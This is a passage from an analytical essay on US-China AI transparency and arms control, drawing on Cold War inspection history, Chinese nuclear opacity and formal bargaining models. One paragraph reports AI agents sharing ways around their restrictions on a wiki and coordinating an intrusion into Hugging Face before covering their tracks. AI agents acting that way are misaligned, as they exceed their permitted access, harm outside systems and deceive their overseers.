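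Few people, if any, in the American government or the leading laboratories appear to have made this argument explicitly in public, but several have said things consistent with it. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. China's commerce ministry defended the practice as standard in the industry. Two days later Anthropic alleged that some Chinese laboratories had routed users to its Claude model to capture the exchanges for training. People who think a rival can gain this much from a model's answers will probably not want to show that rival how they trained the model.

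That is an inference, though, and their complaint was about taking without permission. Amodei wants the United States to crack down on distillation and chip smuggling, but on 12 September he called for a global slowdown in AI development. He presumably does not think every agreement must favor China. Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

The fear also affects who is willing to talk. ChinaTechNews reports that American officials are skeptical of unofficial dialogues between academics and retired officials because they allege that China sends spies to these meetings.

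Jeannette Chu, by contrast, is one of the former officials whom Chow quotes in favor of talks. Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, said in July that talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going". She also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is close to what the CIA expected in 1951 of the early phases, when each side would describe things in general and neither would open a laboratory. A Chinese official could also quote Chu's remark to show that safety talks are a form of espionage.

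### Who would obey

A different worry is that only one side would keep its word. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue this at length in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

They first argue that American companies would obey a treaty "more or less", because ignoring it could land them in court, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not obey. They compare this with German conduct under the Treaty of Versailles, with Soviet arms control, and with trade agreements from which, in their view, China benefited without meeting its obligations.

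The second reason China would gain, they argue, is that it is behind in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products, and in the hardware to run them. If the agreement slows everyone else down while China speeds up, China closes the gap. A side that cheats also comes to understand a forbidden system better, because it keeps building the system after the honest side has stopped.

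They also don't think inspectors could help. The same model can write a legal brief and, hours later, a fraudulent email campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They conclude that the United States should refuse cooperation and deny China chips, chip-making tools and access to data centers. They disclose in a footnote that Claude largely wrote the middle section of the article, including the passage on verification, and that they edited it. The argument about obedience comes before that section.

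Dodge and Hochberg's point about American courts is strong, but some of their other arguments depend on it more than they admit. A slowdown helps the country that is behind only if that country cheats. If both countries obeyed it, China would stay behind, which is why the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any deal that fixes it permanently in second place. Dodge and Hochberg also say that China strongly prefers arms control for AI. But according to ChinaTechNews, the Chinese government has long resisted bilateral negotiations where it thinks it is behind, and it worries that safety is a pretext for preserving the American lead.

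Versailles does not fit their case very well either. As they acknowledge, the other powers knew about the German violations and lacked the will to respond. Better inspection would not have helped, because the failure was in enforcement.

Their own remedy also needs much checking. They want controls on chips that companies have already sold, and they cite a Singapore case in which prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. If nobody can track chips well enough for a treaty, an embargo will leak too. They could reply that an embargo that stops half the chips still does some good, while a treaty that only one side obeys may be worse than none. That is reasonable, at least for a treaty that limits what each side may build.

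This fear is much less convincing for a treaty that only requires disclosure. Suppose each country carries out 10 large training runs a year, and the United States declares all 10 while China declares six. If the agreement also capped runs at six, American companies would give up four runs and Chinese companies none, which would be a serious loss. If it required only a list, the United States would lose whatever Beijing learned from an honest one, and in return it would learn about six Chinese runs, some of which it may not have known about. The remaining danger is that American officials would take the Chinese list to be complete and relax, but officials who share Dodge and Hochberg's suspicions are unlikely to do that.

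### Verification and its price

If American companies would obey anyway and Chinese companies would not, verification changes only what the Chinese companies do. Dodge and Hochberg's argument, taken alone, is therefore a reason for the United States to insist on inspectors. Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, makes a similar case in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* without assuming that either side is honest. Wagman thinks a workable pact would rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than trust.

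But inspectors would come to California too. People who want as many inspections as possible to catch Chinese cheating often also want as few as possible to protect American methods. The CIA's analysts had this problem in 1951. One can avoid it by refusing any agreement, as Dodge and Hochberg do, or by finding ways to check compliance without exposing the methods.

The United States might also need less inspecting. Dodge and Hochberg count it as a handicap that during the Cold War American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" while a treaty was in force, but this also made American promises easier to believe. An American company that hid a training run would risk employees talking to reporters and courts ordering it to produce its records. If Beijing believed that employees or courts would expose a false declaration, it could accept fewer visits to American laboratories, which would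 put fewer methods at risk.

It is less clear how far Beijing should believe this. Some embarrassing American failures have come out. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, recalls that OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on a defunct German wiki, sharing ways around their restrictions. Later, nearly 700 of the company's agents coordinated an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and then covered their tracks. But both incidents left evidence on other people's computers, whereas a training run inside a company's own data center might leave none. The American government also kept the U-2 flights from the public for almost four years. The flights broke no arms control treaty, but they show that an open state can keep a large secret.

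Finally, much useful reporting does not involve methods. A government could use the new US-China channel for AI incidents to warn that a company's agents had broken into an outside network. It would not need to explain how the company had trained them. A declaration of a large training run could include its size and date but omit the data and method. The CIA's analysts had roughly this in mind when they wanted inspectors to count weapons and ignore their specifications.

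Even from a bare number, a rival can learn that a more efficient way to train a model exists. Suppose that an American laboratory declares that it used 100 units of compute to train a model, and that Chinese researchers, after trying the model, estimate that they would have needed 300 to match it. They now know that some method, or better data, saves two-thirds of the compute. They don't know what it is, but they know it is worth looking for, which can keep a laboratory from giving up too early.

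The rule against inspecting research is harder to apply to AI than it was to armies. In 1951, inspectors who counted only divisions, ships and aircraft would have seen most of what either side could use in a war that year. But the AI model that most worries both governments may be one that a company finished last month and has not released, and it would be in the kind of laboratory that the CIA wanted to keep inspectors out of.

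## The view that transparency favors the stronger side

A weaker state can lose from mutual transparency even if its rival is just as secretive, because the stronger state can do more with what it learns. On this view, American inspection proposals threatened the Soviet Union mainly because the United States had more bombers, and much less because it had a free press.

Nikita Khrushchev's son Sergei gave an account of this kind in American Heritage's *The Day We Shot Down the U-2* (2026). His father came home from Geneva with a yellow brochure advertising Open Skies. Its photographs, taken from six miles up, zoomed in from a whole city to a man on a lounge chair reading a newspaper. They convinced Khrushchev to keep American aircraft out. Western governments concluded that he was hiding something very dangerous. Sergei wrote that "the Soviets' secret was that they had nothing to hide", and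 that his father feared the West might strike if it learned how weak the country was.

This is a son's recollection, and it makes his father look frightened rather than aggressive, but it is consistent with other evidence. In 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*). With so few missiles, the location of each one mattered, which fits American analysts' judgment in 1963 that Moscow worried most about revealing targets.

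### How secrecy protects a small force

Suppose B has 10 missiles in fixed silos, and A can destroy any silo it has found. A has found all 10 but can't rule out an eleventh. One missile could destroy a city, so A will probably not attack. If B then announces that it has exactly 10, A knows that it has found them all. B may have lost its deterrent by revealing only that number, without any locations. A, which has 1,000 missiles, could publish its own number without that danger.

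The Chinese nuclear scholar Wu Riqiang uses the term "first-strike uncertainty" for an attacker's doubt that it can destroy all of its rival's missiles, and argues that a small arsenal deters only if this uncertainty is high enough. The weak state still has to let its rival know that the missiles exist, since an unknown force can't deter anyone, but it wants to hide how to destroy them all.

Openness can also hurt a weak state when nobody attacks. In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, two states bargain over something they both want, and either can fight instead. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and B could expect to get 30 by fighting if its forces were hidden but only 20 if A had inspected them. To avoid a fight, A has to offer B at least 30 if B stays closed but only 20 if it allows inspection, so B loses 10 by opening up. In the model, A already knows that B will build weapons if there is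 no agreement, so B has no reason to hide that it is building them. It stays closed to keep its advantage in a conflict.

However, officials sometimes hide weakness to protect themselves. In 1986 Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, objected in the Politburo that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were, which he called "all that shame". The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that opposition to inspection was basically an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman think he meant weaknesses that threatened Soviet leaders' positions, rather than ones the United States could exploit in a war. Outsiders have a hard time telling the two motives apart, because a general who fears embarrassment will also say that he is protecting the country.

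### Why this is a different objection

The complaint about open societies is that one side reveals more new information than the other. The complaint about strength would apply even if both sides had been equally secretive. Suppose two equally secretive states, A with 1,000 missiles and B with 10, give each other full lists of where their missiles are. A has revealed 100 times as many locations as B, but A can now destroy B's entire force, and B can't destroy A's.

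The two objections are hard to tell apart in the Cold War record, because the Soviet Union in the 1950s was both more secretive and weaker than the United States, and either would have been a reason to refuse transparency. But they call for different remedies. If the problem is the difference in openness, the secretive state could reveal less, so that both sides give up about the same amount of new information. If it is the difference in strength, the stronger state has to disarm or show its forces first. The Soviet demand for disarmament before inspection fits the second remedy much better.

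### The Chinese case for nuclear opacity

Chinese officials have made the argument from weakness more openly than the Soviets did. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, told a Russian newspaper that transparency about doctrine, meaning when a state would use nuclear weapons, differs from transparency about numbers (*Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant*, Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2020). He considered China the most transparent nuclear power on doctrine because it promises unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons first. But he said China needed some ambiguity about numbers, since its force was extremely limited and the American arsenal was about 6,000.

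The promise never to fire first makes secrecy more important, because a state that keeps it needs missiles that can survive an attack. Fu added that American missile defenses also threatened China's deterrent. If three of 10 missiles survive and the defenses can stop all three, an attacker has little to fear.

In a chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, Wu (2016) found that most Chinese scholars held views close to the official one. One of these scholars, Teng Jianqun, wrote that strong and weak countries cannot be "measured according to the same standard of transparency". In 1993 Peng Qingyuan, a Chinese legislator, told an international conference of parliamentarians that the countries with the largest and most sophisticated arsenals should take the lead in disclosing them.

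Not every Chinese expert defends the present amount of secrecy. Yang Chengjun thinks that excessive secrecy reflects a lack of confidence. Chinese military websites have complained that the destroyer *Guangzhou* opened to the Russian public in 2007 but not to the Chinese public until 2010. The delay is unlikely to have protected the ship from foreign attack. Li Bin expects China to rely less on hiding how many weapons it has and more on hiding where they are. That would allow more openness, because if B moves its 10 missiles around on trucks, A gains little from knowing how many there are.

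The argument from weakness is also less convincing than it was in 2020, when Fu cited an American estimate that China had a little over 200 warheads. *Arsenal and Missile Types*, from NTI, a nonprofit that tracks nuclear weapons, now puts the figure at 600, with 1,000 expected by 2030. Yet China's State Council Information Office (2025) still held in its November white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, that transparency should be voluntary and fit each country's own conditions. If weakness were the whole reason for secrecy, this position would probably have softened as the arsenal roughly tripled. Chinese officials could answer that the American arsenal is still several times larger. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* adds that Beijing has regarded most measures to reduce nuclear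 risk as harmful, because they would make its retaliatory force less secure.

Opacity has hurt China too. Wu writes that it has led some foreign scholars to believe, wrongly, that China has many more warheads than people commonly think, and so to oppose further cuts in their own countries' arsenals. In 2020 the American negotiator Marshall Billingslea spoke of 1,000 Chinese warheads while the Pentagon's report put the number in the low 200s, and Fu would confirm neither figure. In The Tribune's *China reaffirms its opaque nuclear posture*, the analyst Tong Zhao thinks Beijing severely underestimates the importance of transparency as reassurance.

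Zhao also thinks that Chinese leaders built up the arsenal largely because they believed that looking weak encouraged American assertiveness, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*. Secrecy can keep a rival from learning exactly how weak a state is, but the rival can still overestimate or underestimate the state's strength.

### Intentions first, and trust before transparency

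Chinese officials and scholars also disagree with Americans about what a state should be transparent about. In the 2025 white paper, the Chinese government wrote that transparency about intentions and policies has "the most practical significance". Scholars in Wu's survey argue that the number of weapons is unimportant when intentions are friendly, pointing out that the United States worries about North Korean nuclear weapons but not British ones.

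Western scholars reply that a government can lie about its intentions and can change them much faster than its forces. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a similar problem in AI competition. State A may gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI, and only A knows whether it would use that advantage to violate State B's sovereignty. If A is restrained, it would like to prove it, but a promise alone isn't enough because an aggressive A could make the same promise.

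China backs its nuclear promise with its conduct, since according to Wu it keeps its warheads off alert in peacetime, a posture poorly suited to a surprise attack. But this can reassure a rival only if the rival can see how China keeps its warheads. Evidence about intentions therefore often requires some openness about capabilities, which China is reluctant to give.

In 2009 Major General Qian Lihua of the defense ministry said that military transparency rests on mutual trust, and that American arms sales to Taiwan and surveillance near China's coast had damaged that trust. Zhou Bo, another writer in the survey, holds that transparency can only result from trust. American negotiators, by contrast, usually expect inspections and data exchanges to build trust gradually.

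Wu traces the difference to a holistic tradition in Chinese thought of settling the overall relationship first and expecting the details to follow. Wu thinks the Chinese approach produces nothing when the overall relationship is stuck, while the Western approach can produce many small agreements that never add up to trust. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) claims that progress came when Chinese leaders believed other nuclear powers were moving toward their ideas, and that these hopes were repeatedly disappointed.

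Culture may explain less than Wu suggests, because any weak state has reason to want reassurance before it discloses information. Khrushchev also wanted trust before disclosure in 1959, and his position did not come from Chinese philosophy.

Some Chinese scholars suspect that Washington doesn't want its requests for transparency to succeed. Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng describe a "dilemma of transparency", in which the United States asks for disclosures that its rival is bound to find suspicious, and gains most when the rival refuses and looks bad. Some American officials hoped to benefit from Soviet refusals in much the same way.

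### Whether the argument carries over to AI

Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, applies the Chinese view of trust to AI in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*. Xiao writes that Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation than as a result of it, so formal cooperation on sensitive technology can seem riskier than none. But Xiao thinks AI is changing this, because an accident could spread across borders whether or not the two governments trust each other. Xiao therefore proposes limited exchanges about system failures and accidents, to reduce the chance of miscalculation rather than to establish trust. This departs only modestly from putting trust first, since an accident report needn't reveal how strong a country's AI is.

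A country that is behind in AI still has reasons to hide its position, one of which is the risk of sabotage. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions that some recent proposals would sustain US–China cooperation through the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centers. Unlike missiles, large data centers are hard to hide, and an attack on one would not destroy a trained model if the developer had copied it elsewhere. But an attack could stop the next training run, and an attacker would want to know which building mattered most.

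Export controls are a more immediate worry. Daley points out that someone monitoring a computing cluster could learn where a state's bottlenecks are and how fast it can mobilize its chips. Suppose China declared that a large training run depended on chips rented in one foreign country. American officials, who tightened the rules on such rentals in November, would know which country to examine next.

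But a follower may also want to know how far the leader has progressed. If a rival is about to train a much more capable model, early warning gives the follower time to strengthen its defenses, speed up its own work or ask for talks. Daley observes that if a large lead brings a lasting advantage, warning weakens that advantage, so a follower may welcome monitoring while the leader has no incentive to join it. In this case the claim that transparency favors the stronger side seems to fail, because the weaker side gains most from warning, though the leader may refuse monitoring for that reason.

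The leader may agree if it isn't sure its lead will last, or if it gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution* models one such bargain, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

### When rivals learn how far apart they are

A follower also has to consider whether the leader will slow down or speed up after seeing the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied this with a model of two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each state starts with some capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Dropping all safety adds one unit of performance. The winner uses the technology, and the less safety it kept, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states.

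In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins and both states know the gap, the leader's level of safety is the gap divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of one. Enmity is the share of the prize that a state loses if its rival wins safely. If enmity is 0.9, a leader with a gap of 0.9 or more is fully safe and there is no disaster. The chance of disaster is 50 percent with a gap of 0.45 and 90 percent with a gap of 0.09. Revealing the gap therefore makes the race safer if the gap is wide, but much more dangerous if it is narrow.

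A state that knows its rival's capability may relax if the rival is far behind, or panic if it is close. Secrecy removes both effects because each state knows only its own capability. Public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy if small leads decide the race. It is safer if luck plays a larger part, because a state then gains too little from cutting corners to be tempted, even when the gap is narrow. With strong enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the switch comes where a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning.

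Some of their historical cases fit better than others, and *Sputnik*, the first satellite, fits best. Eisenhower had given the American satellite program low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957 showed that the Soviets were ahead. The United States launched its own satellite within four months, and the space race began. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, but it also had no neighbor close to building one.

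The missile race shows the danger for a weak state of hiding its weakness while boasting of its strength. In 1957 Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the U.S. Air Force expected hundreds of them as early as 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might have held back if the Soviets had proved the claim, but the Soviets had very few missiles to show. Secrecy hid this, and the United States armed itself against the force Khrushchev had claimed. It kept building after it learned the truth in 1961 and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, which fits poorly with the idea that a leading state is calmed by seeing how far ahead it is.

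A follower also doesn't always give up when it sees that it is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their own risk of a setback. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, and those who were ahead less often. This finding was exploratory, and it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. A clearer result was that players took more risks after their opponent had done so. All players could see their rival's choices, so the experiment can't show whether secrecy would have been safer.

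For AI, these results suggest that a follower should worry most about revealing that it is close to the leader. If an exchange showed that Chinese laboratories were a month behind, American companies would have a strong reason to skip tests. If it showed that they were two years behind, the companies could be more cautious, but American officials might conclude that the export controls were working and keep them.

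Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh modeled two companies that can race or keep pace with safety research, and found that mutual restraint is harder to sustain if each sees the other's progress only after a delay. If new models stay hidden inside a company for six months, a company that breaks a mutual slowdown can build a lead of up to six months before its rival responds. A one-month delay would limit that lead to one month. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. So although the follower's secrecy may protect it from a sprint by the leader, the leader's secrecy could hide such a sprint from the follower.

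## The case that both sides can gain

The objections so far concern which side would lose more by being seen. Even if they are right, both sides may be better off with an agreement than without one. If two rivals each build 100 missiles and the balance between them stays the same, both have spent money without gaining an advantage. Agreeing not to build the missiles would save both sides that money, provided each could tell whether the other was complying. Military budgets are large; Coe and Vaynman put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion.

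### Gaining more than a rival, and gaining at all

Suppose the treaty in the map case also lets each state cancel a bomber program, saving A $40 billion and B $20 billion. A learned 80 locations while B learned 10, and A saved twice as much money, so A gains relative to B. But B also gains in absolute terms, unless losing its secrets costs it more than $20 billion.

B might still refuse if it expects A to spend the extra savings on something that threatens B. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game-theoretic model to link this worry to the constraints states face, whereas earlier theorists had mostly attributed it to what states want. On this view, B should mind A's larger gain much more if A can turn it into a weapon.

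According to *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991), worry about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when more states are competing. It also matters less if the two states were not already in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither cheated. The United States and China come close to the two-state case in AI, so Snidal's result is less comforting here than it is for, say, trade among 30 countries.

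### How the bargain works

Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model, which helps explain why a weak state stays closed, also shows when a deal can leave both sides better off. In the model, state A can monitor state B, which can arm. In each period, A either takes a costly action against B, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can invest in new arms without telling A.

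An investment takes resources and may fail. If it works, A finds out at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it fails, A may not notice the attempt, though A is more likely to notice if B has let inspectors in.

Each side also has a conflict value, which is what it can expect if bargaining breaks down into war or an arms race. B's is highest once it has new arms. If B opens up to inspectors before then, A's conflict value may rise and B's may fall, because they learn about more than the forbidden weapons.

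Without a deal, A offers B as little as B will accept, and B arms to get better offers. A may respond by attacking or arming. Under a deal, B stops arming and A offers more than it has to. The generous offers end if A catches B cheating.

### How well A has to see

The simplest deal has no inspectors, and A relies on newspapers, spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman show that such a deal is possible if

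δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(Wn − Vp)

The values below are illustrative and describe no real country.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff next period is worth today, as a fraction | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment in arms works | 0.1 |
| k | Cost of that investment to B | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that A notices an investment that failed | to be found |
| Wn | B's conflict value once it has the new arms | 9 |
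| Vp | What B can expect after A catches it and the deal ends | 4 |
| S | Surplus: what the two save by having a deal | 1 |

The thing in dispute yields 1 each period. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, it is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10, in total. Without a deal, A can expect 5 and B can expect 4, and the conflict destroys the remaining 1, which is the surplus a deal would save.

The right side of the inequality is B's expected net gain from cheating. B invests 0.2 for a one-in-ten chance of going from 4 to 9. That chance is worth 0.45 after discounting, so the net gain is 0.25. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating. B loses its reward for good behavior if the investment works, which reveals the cheating, or if it fails and A notices. That reward can't be more than the whole surplus, or A would do better without the deal.

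Putting in the numbers gives 0.09 + 0.81τ ≥ 0.25, so τ must be at least about 0.20. The deal works without inspectors if B is an open society, where A would notice a failed attempt half the time, but it fails if B is a secretive one, where A would notice one in ten, even if B's weapons and motives are the same.

The great powers agreed to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Satellites later allowed countries to detect missile launchers without inspectors too, which helped make the SALT I agreement of 1972 possible.

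A less ambitious limit also needs less monitoring. If the new arms would raise B's conflict value only to 8, the required chance of detection falls to about 0.09, and even the secretive society meets it. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a technically advanced state whose rivals can watch it less closely if it promises to keep no more than 100 nuclear weapons than if it promises to keep none, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. McCloy made a similar point to Khrushchev about the last hidden bomb.

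Visibility also affects how the two sides divide the surplus. When A can see half of B's failed attempts, a reward of about 0.51 is enough to keep B honest, and A can keep the rest. When A can see only a fifth of them, B must receive almost the entire surplus. So a secretive state can, up to a point, demand a larger reward for staying honest. Past that point, the required reward exceeds the surplus and the two sides can't make a deal.

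### How much B can safely show

The secretive society has to let inspectors in, which creates a danger for it. An agreement with inspectors must satisfy the same detection condition and also a security condition:

1 + δWo − k + δ[λWn + (1 − λ)Vc] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Wo is A's conflict value while B is open. Vc, which is 4 in the example, is what B can expect without a deal once it has closed again. The right side is the total of 10 that the two can divide between them.

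The left side is the sum of what the two states could get by breaking the deal. They have already divided this period's 1 by the time B can cheat. A could attack in the next period, using what its inspectors have learned. B could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 3.85 to it. If the sum exceeds 10, no division of the prize can satisfy both states, and one of them will break the agreement.

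In the example, 5.15 is left for A. Since the attack would come a period later, A's conflict value can be as high as 5.15 divided by 0.9, or about 5.72. It was 5 before the inspectors arrived. If they learn enough to raise it to 5.5, B can still be safe. If they learn enough to raise it to 6, A would rather attack than go on making generous offers, and B has good reason to keep the inspectors out.

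The detection threshold also changes once Wo is above 5, because A would then punish cheating by attacking while B is still open, which alters both the surplus and B's punishment. Suppose Wo rises to 5.5. If B's own conflict value falls from 4 to 3.5, A has to notice about 25 percent of failed attempts instead of 20. If B's value stays at 4, A has to notice about 51 percent, because conflict is less wasteful and leaves only half as much surplus to reward B with. So when inspectors learn too much, the deal becomes less safe for B, and A has to ask for more inspection.

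Whether both conditions can be met depends on the details of the inspections. The deal would be possible if inspections raised A's chance of catching B from 0.1 to 0.3 and A's conflict value from 5 to 5.2, but not if they raised the chance to 0.9 and the conflict value to 6, even though A would then be much more likely to catch B.

Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest case of a deal that failed in this way. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction, and Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996. But inspectors needed to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to interview staff of an office that both concealed the weapons programs and guarded Saddam. The United States was also trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like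 these. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. That is probably too strong, because they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, and permanent inspectors would have made that harder. But captured recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

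### Why secretive states usually have more to fear

Coe and Vaynman argue that closed states face the harsher trade-off. They compare two states that might admit inspectors. In the first, civilian companies own the sites, and a free press reports on the economy and the armed forces, so rivals have already read about any corruption, discontented officers or economic weakness. In the second, the government controls the press, and the sites belong to a military that also protects the regime. An inspector there may come across the same kinds of problems, which the government had hidden from foreign enemies and its own people.

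This supports part of the Soviet complaint, since the same inspection can harm the secretive state more. But the comparison changes both the press and the ownership of the sites, which don't always go together. Britain had a free press in 1933, but its government opposed inspection of armaments because inspectors would see what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". British stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. An open society can face a severe trade-off if its most important secret is at the site the inspector has to visit, as the CIA feared for American atomic research.

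In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model so that both states can arm and both can watch. Both states then need a share of the surplus to stay honest. Suppose, again as an illustration, that A could also arm at the same cost and with the same chance of success, that this would take it from 5 to 9, and that B notices half of A's failed attempts. If we ignore any effect of inspection on conflict values, A needs about 0.32 of the surplus to stay honest, which leaves 0.68 for B. A then has to notice about 34 percent of B's failed attempts, up from 20 percent when only B could arm.

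If A were as secretive as B, with only one failed attempt in ten noticed, A would need 0.94 of the surplus to stay honest. The remaining 0.06 would be too little to keep B honest, even under perfect inspection. Because B can already watch A fairly well, A can be trusted with a smaller share. That leaves more for B, so B needs less inspection. A Soviet official who said the Americans were giving nothing in return was overlooking their openness, which contributes to the bargain even though the treaty doesn't mention it.

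Reciprocal access still leaves each side at risk from what the other learns. In the extended model, A can inspect B's territory, shut B's inspectors out of its own and then use what it learned to attack, and B can do the same to A. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal fails if the trade-off is too severe for either side, so an open state with a few very valuable secrets can block an agreement that its secretive rival would accept.

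### What unequal information does to a deal

Neither condition requires the two sides to learn equal amounts, so both could still gain in the map case. Whether they do depends on how far B's 80 locations would raise A's conflict value. If they would raise it too far, B would be right to refuse even if A offered 500 locations in exchange. The Soviet complaint is strong only if it concerns what the United States could do with the information, rather than just how much more it would learn.

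The same test works for AI if "conflict" includes a race to build better models. That reading is reasonable, since Coe and Vaynman count an arms race as conflict. Training methods are riskier to show than chip counts by this test too, because they would probably help a rival more if the agreement collapsed.

The model is about a promise not to arm, though, and the channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September does not limit what either side may build, so using it would not save either side the cost of a race. Any gain would have to come from fewer surprises and misunderstandings, and would probably be smaller than the gain from a working limit. A smaller gain can offset only a little exposure, which is a good reason to begin such an exchange with facts that are nearly harmless to reveal.

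### Whether the model fits AI

Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI, including that B can get its old conflict value back by closing itself again. This is roughly true for missiles on trucks, whose positions are out of date within days, but false for a training method, because the visitors remember it. Once A has learned the method, it could make less generous offers, because B would no longer hide much by closing. B should expect this and ask for more before it opens.

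The model also assumes that A never gets a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number of false alarms would not change their results much, but a deal becomes harder to sustain as the number rises, because an honest state may be punished anyway. False alarms could be common in AI, where forbidden and permitted work may look the same from outside.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this difficulty across 24 military technologies, comparing how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of each and how widely armies and businesses use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals many other secrets when the technology is everywhere. States have almost never reached agreement on technologies with both problems, such as cyber weapons, which Vaynman and Volpe place in a "dead zone". They expect AI to fall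 there too, and suggest that states agree on how to behave and watch for the effects of each other's actions, although a state would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for AI in general but not for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from other AI projects because it would need the very largest data centers, and that no economy could depend on a system that didn't exist yet. They admit that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less compute. Their argument about economic dependence is also weaker for the data centers than for the finished system, because one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis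 and military programs as well as research, as Daley points out.

Better monitoring tools don't always make arms control easier either, because they can also collect information that a state wants to protect, as Vaynman (2021) warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. Daley describes how this could become a cycle in AI. A state that fears what a rival's analysts could infer from its records hands over fewer of them. The rival is then less sure that the state is complying and asks for more access, which increases the state's fear. In the model, better analysis raises both A's chance of noticing and A's conflict value, and the deal can fail if the conflict value rises faster.

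The most serious doubt is whether both sides can still gain when a lead in AI might be decisive. Coe and Vaynman claim that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, even over a weapon that B could build quickly and that would transform the balance of power. Under perfect monitoring, they reason, A would know at once that B was cheating and would be no worse off than without a deal. But they assume that B has only a small chance of success in any one period, which gives A time to react. In the worked example, if that chance rises from 0.1 to 0.25, even perfect detection can't deter B, because the possible gain is too large and comes too soon. If a laboratory could go from an ordinary model to a decisive one before a rival government could respond, inspectors could only report it afterwards.

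A deal also has to give the leader something worth as much as its chance of winning. In the model, A can always offer B a larger share of the prize. It is hard to say what either China or the United States could offer the other for giving up a permanent advantage, or why the side giving up the advantage would expect to keep receiving what it was promised.

Katzke and Futerman answer that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that even the leading state should want to avoid it. The race could start a war, end with a system that nobody controls, or give whoever controls the system enough power to overthrow their own government. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine,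 so even fairly poor verification could be enough.

The conclusion depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. A government that expected to win the race safely might value it at 12. It would then want to race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, and only the prospect of being caught in time for the rival to respond could deter it.

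## What happened when both sides opened their sites

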